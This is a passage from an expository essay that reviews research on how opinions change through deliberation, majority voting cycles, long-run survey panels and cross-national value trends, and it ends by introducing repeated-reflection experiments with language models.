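Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for the same pattern in 21 Deliberative Polls from several countries, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured whether the group's opinions became more alike, whether its average moved towards the nearer end of the 0-to-1 opinion scale, and whether its average moved towards the initial views of members who were male,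 better educated or richer.

| Change within a group | How often it happened | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions became more alike | 59.5% | standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
| Average moved towards the nearer extreme | 45.4% | moved 0.022 the other way |
| Average moved towards advantaged members' views | 44.7% to 48.5% | from 0.015 the other way to 0.008 towards them |

The average fall in the standard deviation is tiny. In a group of 20 with widely spread opinions, one person moving from 0.2 to 0.3 and another from 1 to 0.9 would produce a slightly larger fall. So people who had read the same briefing, heard the same experts and talked to each other all weekend disagreed almost as much at the end as at the beginning.

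The average participant's answer moved by 0.203, or a fifth of the scale. Some of this must be noise. But if all of it had been random, the average opinion in a group of about 15 people would have moved by only about 0.05 on a typical issue, and it actually moved by 0.092.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) separates three kinds of change that such averages can hide: shifts in people's positions relative to one another, changes in the group's spread of opinion, and the softening of extreme views. For example, if two people swap positions, both have changed their minds, but the spread stays the same.

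Luskin and colleagues suggest several reasons why Deliberative Polls differ from discussions that make groups more extreme. Random assignment gives most groups a mixture of opinions, whereas like-minded people can easily finish a discussion without hearing a good argument for the other side. Deliberative Polls also have balanced briefings and expert panels, and participants give their opinions privately. Organisers discourage votes and shows of hands during discussions and don't ask for a consensus, so people have less reason to go along with an emerging majority. Several of these features differ between the polls and the Colorado experiment, so comparing the two doesn't show how much each one matters.

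Everyday political conversation probably resembles the Colorado groups more than a Deliberative Poll, since people mostly talk to others who share their views. The Colorado result is therefore worrying for anyone who expects ordinary discussion to produce agreement, although 63 people from two cities are a small basis for a general conclusion. The result also suggests path dependence, in which two people who start with the same opinion end up disagreeing because they discussed it with different people.

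Luskin and colleagues take their results as a sign that participants were weighing the arguments, because they would expect social pressure to make groups more uniform and more extreme. The results do make strong social pressure unlikely. They are weaker evidence that people were moving towards the attitudes they would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which Luskin and colleagues call "full-consideration" attitudes. The researchers don't measure these attitudes but assume that each person has one on every issue. The reversion after Dallas makes that assumption uncertain.

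The small change in spread is compatible with the finding that the parties moved closer together in Dallas, because the 26 proposals in that analysis were unusually polarized and opinions vary a lot within each party. If two equally large parties have average opinions of 3 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each, and deliberation closes a quarter of the gap between them, the standard deviation of the whole group falls only from 3.2 to 2.9. People may also come to agree that the options run from left to right while still disagreeing about which is best, which matters when a group chooses among them by majority vote.

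## Majority cycles before and after deliberation

A group can lack a settled preference even if every member has one. Suppose three residents disagree about whether their town should close its airport, keep it as it is or expand it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | close | keep | expand |
| David | keep | expand | close |
| Elena | expand | close | keep |

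Each ranking is transitive. But Carla and Elena prefer closing the airport to keeping it, Carla and David prefer keeping it to expanding it, and David and Elena prefer expanding it to closing it. The Marquis de Condorcet described majority cycles like this one in 1785.

If the town votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins. For example, closing beats keeping but then loses to expanding, while keeping beats expanding but then loses to closing. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore decides the result. If any majority could reopen the question, the town's decision could cycle through the three options forever, even if no resident changed their mind.

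### Rankings that fit one line

The cycle depends on Elena, who prefers both extremes to the compromise. If she ranked keeping the airport second, it would beat each other option by two votes to one. An option that beats every other in this way is called a *Condorcet winner*.

A set of rankings is *single-peaked* if we can arrange the options along one line so that everybody likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) expresses the same condition as no ranking having a valley along the line. Carla's and David's rankings meet it on the line close–keep–expand, but Elena's has a valley at keep, which she ranks last.

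Single-peaked rankings can't produce a cycle. Suppose an odd number of voters are lined up from left to right by their favourites. The middle voter's favourite beats any option to its right, because that voter and everyone to their left prefer it, and they are a majority. It beats any option to its left for the same reason. The argument also works for any three of the options taken alone, so one of them beats the other two and the three can't form a cycle. Longer cycles are impossible too, because they would contain a cycle of three.

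In a large group, somebody will nearly always break the pattern. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, therefore measured how close a group comes:

S = m/n

Here n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings all fit the same line. Suppose nine people discuss the airport, and two of them change their minds:

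| Ranking | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| close > keep > expand | 3 | 3 |
| keep > expand > close | 3 | 3 |
| expand > close > keep | 3 | 1 |
| expand > keep > close | 0 | 2 |

With three options, a ranking fits a line unless it puts the middle option last. Before the discussion, three people put each option last, so six of the nine rankings fit whichever option goes in the middle, and S is 0.67. Afterwards, only one person puts keeping the airport last, so eight rankings fit with that option in the middle, and S is 0.89. Keeping now beats closing by 5 to 4 and expanding by 6 to 3, so the cycle has gone. Nobody has changed their favourite, so the group is still split evenly between the three options. If only one person had changed their ranking, S would have been 0.78 and the cycle would have remained.

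If nobody is indifferent between any of the options, the minimum value of S is 0.67 with three options, 0.33 with four and 0.13 with five, so S is hard to compare between issues with different numbers of options.

### What changed in nine Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues calculated S for 13 issues in nine Deliberative Polls, using rankings from before and after each weekend of discussion. Electricity companies in Texas commissioned six of the polls. The others were about the British monarchy (1996), Australia's head of state (1999), and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut (2002). The figures for Texas are averages over several polls.

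| Issue | Options | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas: how to meet electricity needs (6 polls) | 4 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| New Haven: sharing property tax between towns | 4 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Texas: goals of electricity policy (3 polls) | 4 or 5 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| New Haven: the future of the airport | 3 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Australia: head of state | 3 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Britain: changes to the monarchy | 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

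Over the 13 issues, S rose by 0.10 on average. It rose on all ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but hardly changed on average for the three that people had already heard a lot about. List and colleagues had predicted this, because they expected everyday conversation to have brought people's rankings into line on well-known issues. The monarchy doesn't fit that explanation, because the British had discussed it a great deal without their rankings falling into line. Its S was slightly below the usual minimum of 0.67 both before and after deliberation, which is possible because some people were indifferent between options.

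Most of these polls had no control group, but two comparisons suggest that the discussions had an effect. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. In each half, S for tax sharing rose mostly or entirely around the time that half discussed it. In Australia, participants moved from favouring a directly elected president to favouring one appointed by parliament, while people who had not taken part still favoured direct election.

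Part of the rise in S probably also came from people forming a preference for the first time. In the published counts for one Texas poll, only 149 of the 232 participants had a first choice among the policies before deliberation, compared with 224 afterwards. S is a share of all participants, and people without a first choice presumably count as not fitting the line. Without them, the average rise over the 13 issues shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.05, and S falls slightly in four of the six Texas polls on policies. The rises on tax sharing (0.57 to 0.82) and on the goals of electricity policy remain after this correction.

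On the ten issues where they could, List and colleagues also compared participants who knew more about the issue at the end with those who knew less. S rose by an average of 0.15 among the better informed and 0.05 among the rest. On Australia's head of state, it rose from 0.79 to 0.88 among the better informed and fell from 0.86 to 0.68 among the others. The two groups had almost the same average S beforehand, so the better informed probably hadn't just arrived with more orderly preferences. But they may also be more careful when they fill in a questionnaire, so this doesn't prove that learning caused the difference.

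All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussions, so these polls provide no example of deliberation removing a cycle at the top of a group's ranking. On eight of the issues, however, the winner after deliberation was a different option.

### Agreeing about the question

People's first choices did not generally converge after deliberation, so growing agreement on a favourite does not explain why their rankings became more aligned. List and colleagues measured this agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding up the results. The index is 1 if everybody has the same favourite and 0.25 if people divide equally between four options. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell by 0.05 on average.

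List calls the alternative *meta-agreement*, in which people agree on what a dispute is about but not on how to resolve it. He and his colleagues describe it as a process with three steps:

1. People find a consideration that divides them, such as the cost of electricity against the harm to the environment.
2. They place the options in the same order. Coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas is cleaner and more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still.
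3. They each choose a favourite and rank the other options by how far they are from it.

Someone who cares most about the environment will then rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Someone who cares most about cost will rank them in reverse order, but nobody has a reason to put gas last.

However, S only describes the pattern of rankings, and the same pattern can arise in other ways. For example, people may copy the ranking of a politician they trust, and politicians' rankings may already lie along one line. The larger gains among better-informed participants are some evidence against this, but List and colleagues did not directly measure how people understood the issues.

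Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that meta-agreement may require even more of people than agreeing on the answer. One of their examples is a choice between banning religious schools, allowing private ones and funding them publicly. These options run from the least to the most religious education. A mother who cares most about equal treatment might accept either a ban or public funding for everyone, but rank private schools last because only some families can afford them. She understands how the options are ordered by religious education, but her ranking would fit that order only if she set aside her concern for equal treatment.

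According to a summary in Sahrani (2025), *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, Ottonelli and Porello also argue that the two ends of the line must rest on reasons that nobody can accept at the same time. Otherwise people may start to value a balance between them, which adds another dimension. This is a strong objection to the idea that discussion will make rankings fully single-peaked while leaving people free to care about different things. It matters less if the aim is only to avoid cycles, since in the airport example one person out of nine could have a ranking that isn't single-peaked without bringing the cycle back.

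### When discussion creates a cycle

Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated deliberation on a computer. The simulated people take turns to announce their rankings of three options. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking that minimises

b × (distance from their own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the announced ranking)²

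where b is the weight they give to their own opinion. Discussion usually made the rankings more orderly, in a version of single-peakedness that lets people have more than one favourite. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, it tended to create cycles.

Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 people and no ties in their rankings. No cycles remained when b was below 0.73. Between about 0.73 and 0.85, some groups that started without a cycle ended up with one. This happened under only one of the three measures of distance between rankings, the one that counts the pairs of options that two people rank differently.

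The formula explains how this happens. Suppose b is 0.8:

| Pairs ranked differently from the speaker | Score for not moving | Score for changing one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The lower score wins, so people change their ranking only when a speaker's is the exact reverse of their own, and then they change one pair. This continues until no two people have opposite rankings, which leaves at most three different rankings in the group. These may be neighbours, such as A > B > C, B > A > C and B > C > A, which are single-peaked with B in the middle. But they may also be A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, the same pattern as the three residents' rankings. If none of these three is held by a majority, the group's majority preferences form a cycle, and nobody will change their ranking again.

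By this formula, people behave this way when b is between 0.75 and 0.83, close to the range Sahrani found. Above 0.83 nobody moves, so discussion can't remove a cycle present at the start. Below 0.75 people also respond to less extreme disagreement and end up too close together to form a cycle.

The result depends on how we measure distance, so it doesn't predict how often real discussions create cycles. The simulated people also announce rankings without giving reasons, so they can't discover a shared way of looking at the issue. Sahrani built another model in which people also discuss where the candidates stand on each policy. In that model, discussion reduced cycles and made rankings more single-peaked. But when Sahrani tested the model's account of opinion change on data from the America in One Room experiment, the simulated people came to agree far more than the real participants had.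 A participant's original opinion predicted their final one better than the model did.

Even when simulated discussion produces orderly rankings, the result can depend on who speaks first. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy ran a version of the 2021 model with groups of up to 99 people and chose the first speaker at random. In large groups, the final majority ranking was about half as far from the first speaker's original ranking as from other people's. Groups in which the first speaker had more influence also tended to become more orderly.

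### Few cycles in elections, more elsewhere

Majority cycles are very rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American elections with ranked ballots. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries and inferred respondents' rankings from how much they liked each party or candidate. It found a cycle at the top in only one, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared after a correction for underrepresented groups of voters.

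Rankings of other things produce a Condorcet winner less often. Only 74% of the 22,309 internet polls in Todd and Volić's data had one, although some of the rest may have had ties rather than cycles. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates the two. In its data on rankings of cities, 37% of cases had a Condorcet winner and another 28% had an option that beat or tied with every other. The remaining 35% must have had a cycle at the top.

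Elections may have few cycles because voters choose between a handful of parties or candidates, and mostly judge them along one or two political divides. More options create more opportunities for a cycle, since three options contain only one set of three, while ten contain 120 and a hundred contain 161,700. If one set of three in 10,000 formed a cycle, a choice between a hundred options would contain about 16 such cycles on average. Many of these would be harmless, because some other option would beat everything in them. But *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a 1981 theorem by C. E. Bell that, if people's rankings are random and there are enough options, a single majority cycle will almost certainly run through all of them.

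Real preferences are not random, and if they were single-peaked, there would be no majority cycles however many options people had. But rankings fit a single line less easily when the options differ in several ways. For example, Carla, David and Elena might have to divide £100, with each wanting as much as possible.

| Proposal | Carla | David | Elena | Who prefers it to the proposal above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
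| First | £50 | £50 | £0 | |
| Second | £60 | £0 | £40 | Carla and Elena |
| Third | £0 | £45 | £55 | David and Elena |
| First again | £50 | £50 | £0 | Carla and David |

Every possible division loses to another, because two people can always take money from the third and share it. All three already understand the proposals perfectly, so more information wouldn't end the cycle, but discussion could if it changed what they care about. If Carla and David came to prefer an equal division to any other, it would beat every alternative by at least two votes to one, even if Elena still wanted all the money.

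## How values change over decades

Most of the evidence so far covers minutes, weeks or months. Long-running surveys show how people's values change over years and decades, but they rarely record why the answers changed. Reflection is one possible cause, but so are growing wealth, pressure to agree with other people, political power, and younger people or migrants joining the population.

### Whether changed answers last

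Between 2006 and 2014, the General Social Survey followed three groups of American adults, interviewing each group three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used these interviews to test whether people have settled dispositions, to which they return after temporary changes, or update their views in ways that last. Their test predicts a person's third answer from the first two:

y(3) = α + φβ × y(2) + (1 − φ)β × y(1)

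Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third one, and φ is the share of the weight on the second answer. The constant α adjusts for the average answer. φ is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, and closer to 1 if changes last.

If α is 0 and β is 1, a φ of 0.62 means that the person in the first section who answered 80 and then 60 would be predicted to answer about 68 next, close to the 70 expected from a settled disposition. More than three quarters of Kiley and Vaisey's estimates of φ were below 0.62, so most people's answers looked much more like temporary departures from a baseline than lasting changes.

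"Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data" (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) tested 183 attitudes, beliefs and habits for lasting change. It found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of them, and for most of the other 108 the evidence was weak. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If all the changes had been noise, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have repeated the new answer.

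Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, made a lasting change. The true number is probably closer to 37, or 1.6%, because the 129 people they expected to repeat their new answer by chance would include some who had changed for good. If 37 people changed permanently and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total is 37 + 110 = 147, which matches the number who repeated it.

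Lasting change was more common when something outside a person's mind helped maintain it. For example, people who start going to church make friends there, and a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it. Changes of political party also lasted more often than changes in how liberal or conservative people considered themselves. There was no evidence of lasting change in the latter after age 30.

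Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed some lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were also changing their positions. The public debate may have led people to reconsider, or they may have followed their party's leaders. The survey didn't record people's reasons, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Vaisey and Kiley later analysed the three groups separately with another statistical method. Of the 536 combinations of question and group, 71% fitted settled dispositions better and 16% fitted lasting change better. Only three items, none of them a moral or political view, showed lasting change in every group: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to bars.

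### Slow change over longer periods

Four years may be too short to notice slow change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* used surveys that followed people for up to 36 years and fitted a separate straight line to each person's answers. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, reports that this study found lasting change on 297 of 428 questions, but that people moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations per decade on average. If the standard deviation is 20 points, that is 1.4 points a decade, or 7 points over fifty years for someone who always moves in the same direction.

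Edelmann and colleagues think that researchers had spent too much effort on whether adults change and too little on how much. They proposed this measure:

ω = lasting change within people / (lasting change within people + stable differences between people)

If stable differences between people account for 60% of the variation in answers, lasting change for 6%, and temporary changes and errors for 34%, then ω is 6/(60 + 6), or 0.09. That is about the median for the 609 questions analysed, from seven surveys in five countries. The highest value was 0.26. Confidence in the press had an ω of 0.16 and confidence in religious leaders 0.05, although both had shown lasting change in Kiley and Vaisey's test.

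People may change a lot over their lives even when ω is low, because the stable differences between them include every change they made before their first interview. When Edelmann and colleagues left out each person's last interview, ω usually fell, so following people for longer reveals more change.

The straight lines can hide cycles. Someone who spends ten years becoming more religious and the next ten returning to their earlier views has a flat line, so the whole episode counts as temporary variation. Temporary variation typically made up 22% to 37% of the total. Some of it must be careless answers, but it could also include slow cycles lasting much of a person's adult life.

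Education might be expected to make people reflect more. On over 80% of the American questions, lasting change made up a smaller share of the variation among graduates than among non-graduates. Graduates may have reached a fixed point sooner, or they may have become less open to new information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give both groups the same new information and compare their responses.

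The introduction to a special issue of *Political Psychology*, *Adult belief change* (2025), concludes that adults' attitudes are less settled than researchers had thought. This conclusion is compatible with Edelmann and colleagues' results if most people change a little.

It is also possible that a few people change a lot. If average support for a policy rises by 0.1 standard deviations, everyone may have moved by 0.1, one person in ten may have moved by a full standard deviation, or 55% may have moved up by a full standard deviation and 45% down by as much. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2025), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, looked for ways to tell such possibilities apart. They simulated a million versions of how Americans' views on legalising marijuana might have changed, and 911 of them closely matched the survey. In some of these, most people changed slightly, while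 in others a small group changed a lot.

Keskintürk and colleagues had even less success in identifying who had changed. In simulations based on the marijuana question, they typically identified only 43% of the people who had changed, even though they knew how many there were and how far they had moved. For a question about abortion on which average opinion had barely moved, the data were consistent both with no change at all and with equal numbers of people changing in opposite directions. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that individuals have reached fixed points.

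### How a society changes when few adults do

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Kiley and Vaisey note that thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Much of a change this large can happen without individuals changing their minds, through *generational replacement*, in which older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood.

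Suppose a country has six equally large generations of adults, ten years apart. Support for some right rises in steps of 10 percentage points, from 30% in the oldest generation to 80% in the youngest, so the average is 55%. Ten years later, the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up in which 90% support the right. The average is now 65%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Kiley and Vaisey think American views on gender, sexual morality and abortion have changed mostly through generational replacement, because people seem to have settled views on these subjects by early adulthood. They draw the same conclusion about marijuana, but replacement is too slow to explain that change. According to Keskintürk and colleagues, support for legalisation rose from roughly 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. If people spend about 60 years as adults, only a sixth of the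 adult population is replaced in a decade. Replacement could then have raised support by at most 17 points, even if everyone who died had opposed legalisation and everyone who reached adulthood supported it.

Most of the other 8 points or so must have come from adults changing their minds. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their test can miss this kind of change, because a shift shared by everyone changes only the constant α. If every respondent became 10 points more favourable between the second and third interviews, α would rise by 10 and φ would stay the same.

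The same problem affects correlations between interviews. *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan* reports that Americans' individual attitudes to homosexuality were remarkably stable while public opinion shifted considerably. Stability here means that people kept their positions relative to one another. If everyone became 20 points more tolerant, their attitudes would still count as perfectly stable.

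When generational replacement changes a society, the change doesn't come from adults revising their preferences. Young people may have reflected on their parents' values and rejected them, or they may have absorbed values from their friends and teachers, as their parents once did. The General Social Survey interviews only adults, so it misses the years in which many of these views form. Surveys that follow the same people from childhood would cover those years. They would also exclude the effects of migration, which can change a country's average opinion without anyone changing their mind.

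### Whether countries are becoming more alike

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel argue that economic development changes people's values in a predictable direction. People who grow up poor and insecure value obedience and conformity, while those who grow up secure care more about self-expression and personal freedom. As countries become richer, each new generation should therefore be more liberal than the last, and countries that become equally rich should end up with similar values.

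The World Values Survey has collected answers from more than 100 countries since 1981. The comparisons below use its first seven waves, which ran until 2022. Countries of similar wealth had similar values, as Inglehart and Welzel would expect. But values have diverged across the 76 countries that took part at least twice. Their differences tended to grow on 27 of the 40 questions asked in every wave.

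They grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom. The standard deviation of the countries' average answers rose by 141% for whether homosexuality can be justified, 61% for euthanasia, and 42% for whether obedience is an important quality in a child. These are some of the changes behind the divergence:

| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
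| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Divorce can be justified (0 = never, 1 = always) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality can be justified (0 = never, 1 = always) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Average income in both Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000 per person. Both became more tolerant of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half, so wealth can't be the only cause of changing values. In Europe, richer countries had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but there was no clear relationship in Asia and Africa.

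Canada and Hong Kong moved in the same direction, so they may still end up with the same values. For example, two hypothetical countries could both start at 0.30 and move towards 0.90, each closing half of the remaining distance every ten years, but with one starting in 1980 and the other in 2010.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early country | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
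| Late country | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Gap | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

Measurements of these countries between 1980 and 2010 would show that they had diverged, but it would be wrong to conclude that they had different fixed points. The real divergence slowed after the 2000s, which might mean that other countries are beginning to catch up, or equally that countries have settled at different values. A delay also wouldn't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more.

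Meanwhile, neighbouring countries have become more alike. Distance predicted differences in values much better in the seventh wave than in the first. Neighbours trade with each other, exchange migrants and often share a religion, so this is weak evidence about reflection. The survey also interviews different people in each wave, so it can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

Values may become more permissive about some behaviour while becoming stricter about others. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 norms of everyday behaviour. Norms were more permissive overall than twenty years earlier, but stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

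Philosophers are interested in convergence because moral realists, who believe that moral questions have objective answers, would expect careful inquiry to bring people closer to agreement. *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes a narrower expectation, that people who are rational, impartial and well informed would not widely disagree. Actual disagreement may come from bias or mistaken beliefs about the facts.

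One experiment that Fitzpatrick discusses tested whether moral disagreement could be explained by mistaken beliefs. Chinese and American students read about officials who framed an innocent man for murder to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to think this was wrong and the Chinese students that it was right, but both groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the man would suffer. Fitzpatrick suggests that both groups value individual liberty and social harmony but weigh them differently. In the computer models of reflective equilibrium, different weights were enough to lead people with the same starting judgements to different conclusions. But the students answered only once, so we don't know whether their disagreement would have survived further reflection.

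### Why public opinion swings back and forth

In 1995 the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. When a room is too cold, a thermostat calls for more heat, and when it is too warm, for less, but its setting stays the same. Many survey questions work this way, because they ask whether the government is doing too much or too little. In Wlezien's model:

demand for more policy = ideal level − current level

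Suppose that people in two countries rate spending on schools after each four-year term of government.

| | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Country A:** spending | 80 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Ideal spending | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Demand | +20 | −20 | +20 | −20 |
| **Country B:** spending | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Ideal spending | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Demand | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

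In country A, two parties take turns in power, one spending less than people want and the other more. People's answers alternate between "too little" and "too much", which looks like a cycle, although the amount they want never changes. In country B, people seem to have a stable view because they say "too little" every time, but the amount they want has risen. These answers alone therefore don't show whether the amount people want is fixed, drifting or cycling.

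James Stimson's *policy mood* index combines many survey questions to track whether Americans want more or less from their government. It tends to become more conservative under Democratic presidents and more liberal under Republican ones. The thermostat model predicts this pattern if people's ideal policies stay between those of the two parties, so the swings are poor evidence that Americans keep changing their minds about what government should do.

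Thermostatic answers can also look like lasting changes of mind in surveys that re-interview the same people. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, public spending was one of only two subjects with a typical φ above 0.6. Those questions ask whether the government spends too much, too little or the right amount, and Kiley and Vaisey point out that answers may have changed because spending policies did.

The clearest case is confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. For the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012, Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews, and φ was 0.95. For the group interviewed from 2010 to 2014, Obama was president throughout, and φ was 0.57. People had stable opinions of each president, but for the first group the question referred to a different president after the first interview.

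Researchers could avoid part of this problem by asking people what level of policy they want instead of whether they want more. But many people have little idea how much the government spends on schools, so their answers might be very noisy.

### Whether better arguments win

Growing wealth, generational replacement and swings in demand can all change public opinion without anyone considering an argument. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) tested a theory that moral opinions change mainly because of arguments. It predicts that a moral position will gain support if people can defend it better than its opposite with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty.

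Such arguments have an advantage because nearly everyone considers them relevant, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity appeal mainly to conservatives. Suppose that in each round of public debate, fairness arguments persuade 10% of a position's opponents to support it, and arguments from authority persuade 5% of its conservative supporters, but none of its liberal supporters, to abandon it. Eventually all liberals will support the position. Support among conservatives will settle at two thirds, because at that level as many conservatives adopt the position in each round (10% of one third) as abandon it (5% of two thirds).

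In this example, public opinion reaches a fixed point, but about 7% of conservatives still change their minds in one direction or the other in every round. So even if argument brings a society's average opinion to a stable position, some of its members may keep returning to positions they have abandoned.

To test the theory, researchers need to know which arguments support which positions. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) asked people in the United States and Britain whether each of eight concerns, such as harm, fairness and purity, applied to a wide range of moral opinions. Different groups within each country largely agreed on which concerns applied. This matters because if only a position's supporters thought fairness supported it, scores based on these answers would measure little more than the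 position's popularity.

Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a study of American opinion on 74 issues. In line with the theory, opinions with a stronger connection to harm and fairness gained support faster. Opinion changed quickly on same-sex marriage, where supporters appeal to fairness and opponents to authority and purity. It changed more slowly on euthanasia, where there are powerful arguments on both sides.

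Strimling and colleagues then tested the theory on 33 moral issues with surveys from 94 societies, and published their analysis plan in advance. Again, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty predicted how norms changed. The effect was stronger in societies that relied more on such arguments. This could help explain why countries have diverged most on issues of personal freedom, since the same arguments would change norms faster in some countries than in others.

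The theory has also produced testable predictions. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (2022), Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson forecast the results of the 2020 General Social Survey before they came out, and also made forecasts for the years up to 2030.

A correlation between arguments and trends doesn't prove that the arguments caused the trends. For example, wealthy and powerful countries may promote positions that happen to be supported by fairness arguments. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, avoided this problem with an experiment in which 375 people read moral arguments about nine issues. *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, reports that arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while conservative arguments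 mostly persuaded conservatives. Wealth and migration can't explain why someone's opinion changes while reading an argument. The effect might not last, though, since much of the opinion change in Deliberative Polls had faded within months.

People may also choose their arguments to suit opinions they hold for other reasons. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found people often using arguments about harm strategically in debates about women's control over their own bodies. This is a serious objection if it applies generally, because an argument people adopt after deciding can't have changed their minds. The objection is weaker if strategic arguments still persuade the people who hear them.

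Public opinion could follow the better arguments even though few adults make lasting changes to their views, because small changes add up if they mostly go the same way. In Kiley and Vaisey's abortion example, about 1.6% of people changed their answer for good within two years. If they had all moved in the same direction and others had followed at the same rate, opinion would have shifted by 8 points in a decade. Arguments may also have more influence on young people who are still forming their views.

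### A moral trend that reversed

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies have moved towards liberal values over the centuries, for example by abolishing slavery and giving women the vote. He thinks the best explanation for so many societies moving in the same direction is that people have gradually recognised objective moral truths.

Values can reverse direction over decades, as American opinion on the death penalty shows. In Gallup's polls, support for the death penalty for murder rose from 42% in 1966 to 80% in 1994, then fell to 53% in 2024. Someone comparing two of these polls could therefore conclude that Americans were moving either toward or away from the liberal position, depending on the years chosen.

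Generational replacement can't account for the rise in support for the death penalty. With the turnover assumed above, a little under half of the adult population would have been replaced between 1966 and 1994. For replacement to explain the rise, support among the new adults would have had to be about 80 percentage points higher than among the people who had died. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds. After 1994, support fell most of the way back.

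Reflection may have led people away from their position on the death penalty and back to it, but changes in crime could also explain this pattern. Violent crime rose steeply in the decades before the early 1990s and then fell. Some people may have believed all along that execution is justified only when murder is common enough to require it, and supported it when the country became more dangerous. Fitzpatrick notes that moral realists explain some differences between societies in this way, as the same principles applied to different circumstances. A yes-or-no poll question can't test this explanation, but asking people at what level of crime they would support the death penalty could.

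A reversal of thirty years doesn't refute Huemer's argument, which concerns much longer periods. A bigger problem for his explanation is that societies did not change independently. Britain, for example, used its navy and treaties to suppress the slave trade abroad, so some countries gave it up under pressure. Fitzpatrick argues that if globalisation reduces moral disagreement because one culture dominates the others, the resulting agreement is no sign that people have found the truth. To separate the effects of moral insight from those of power, we would need to know what people thought in societies that encountered the same arguments but were under different amounts of outside pressure. Opinion polls can't provide this for slavery, because they began after most countries had abolished it.

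## What language models do when reflection is repeated many times

Researchers can return a language model to exactly the same starting point, change one thing, and have it reconsider a question hundreds of times. No study of people allows this. Nobody can rerun a country's history, for example, to see what its people would have concluded under less outside pressure. The results also matter because some proposals would have an AI work out what people would want on reflection. But they depend on how developers built and trained each model, so they are not evidence about human psychology.

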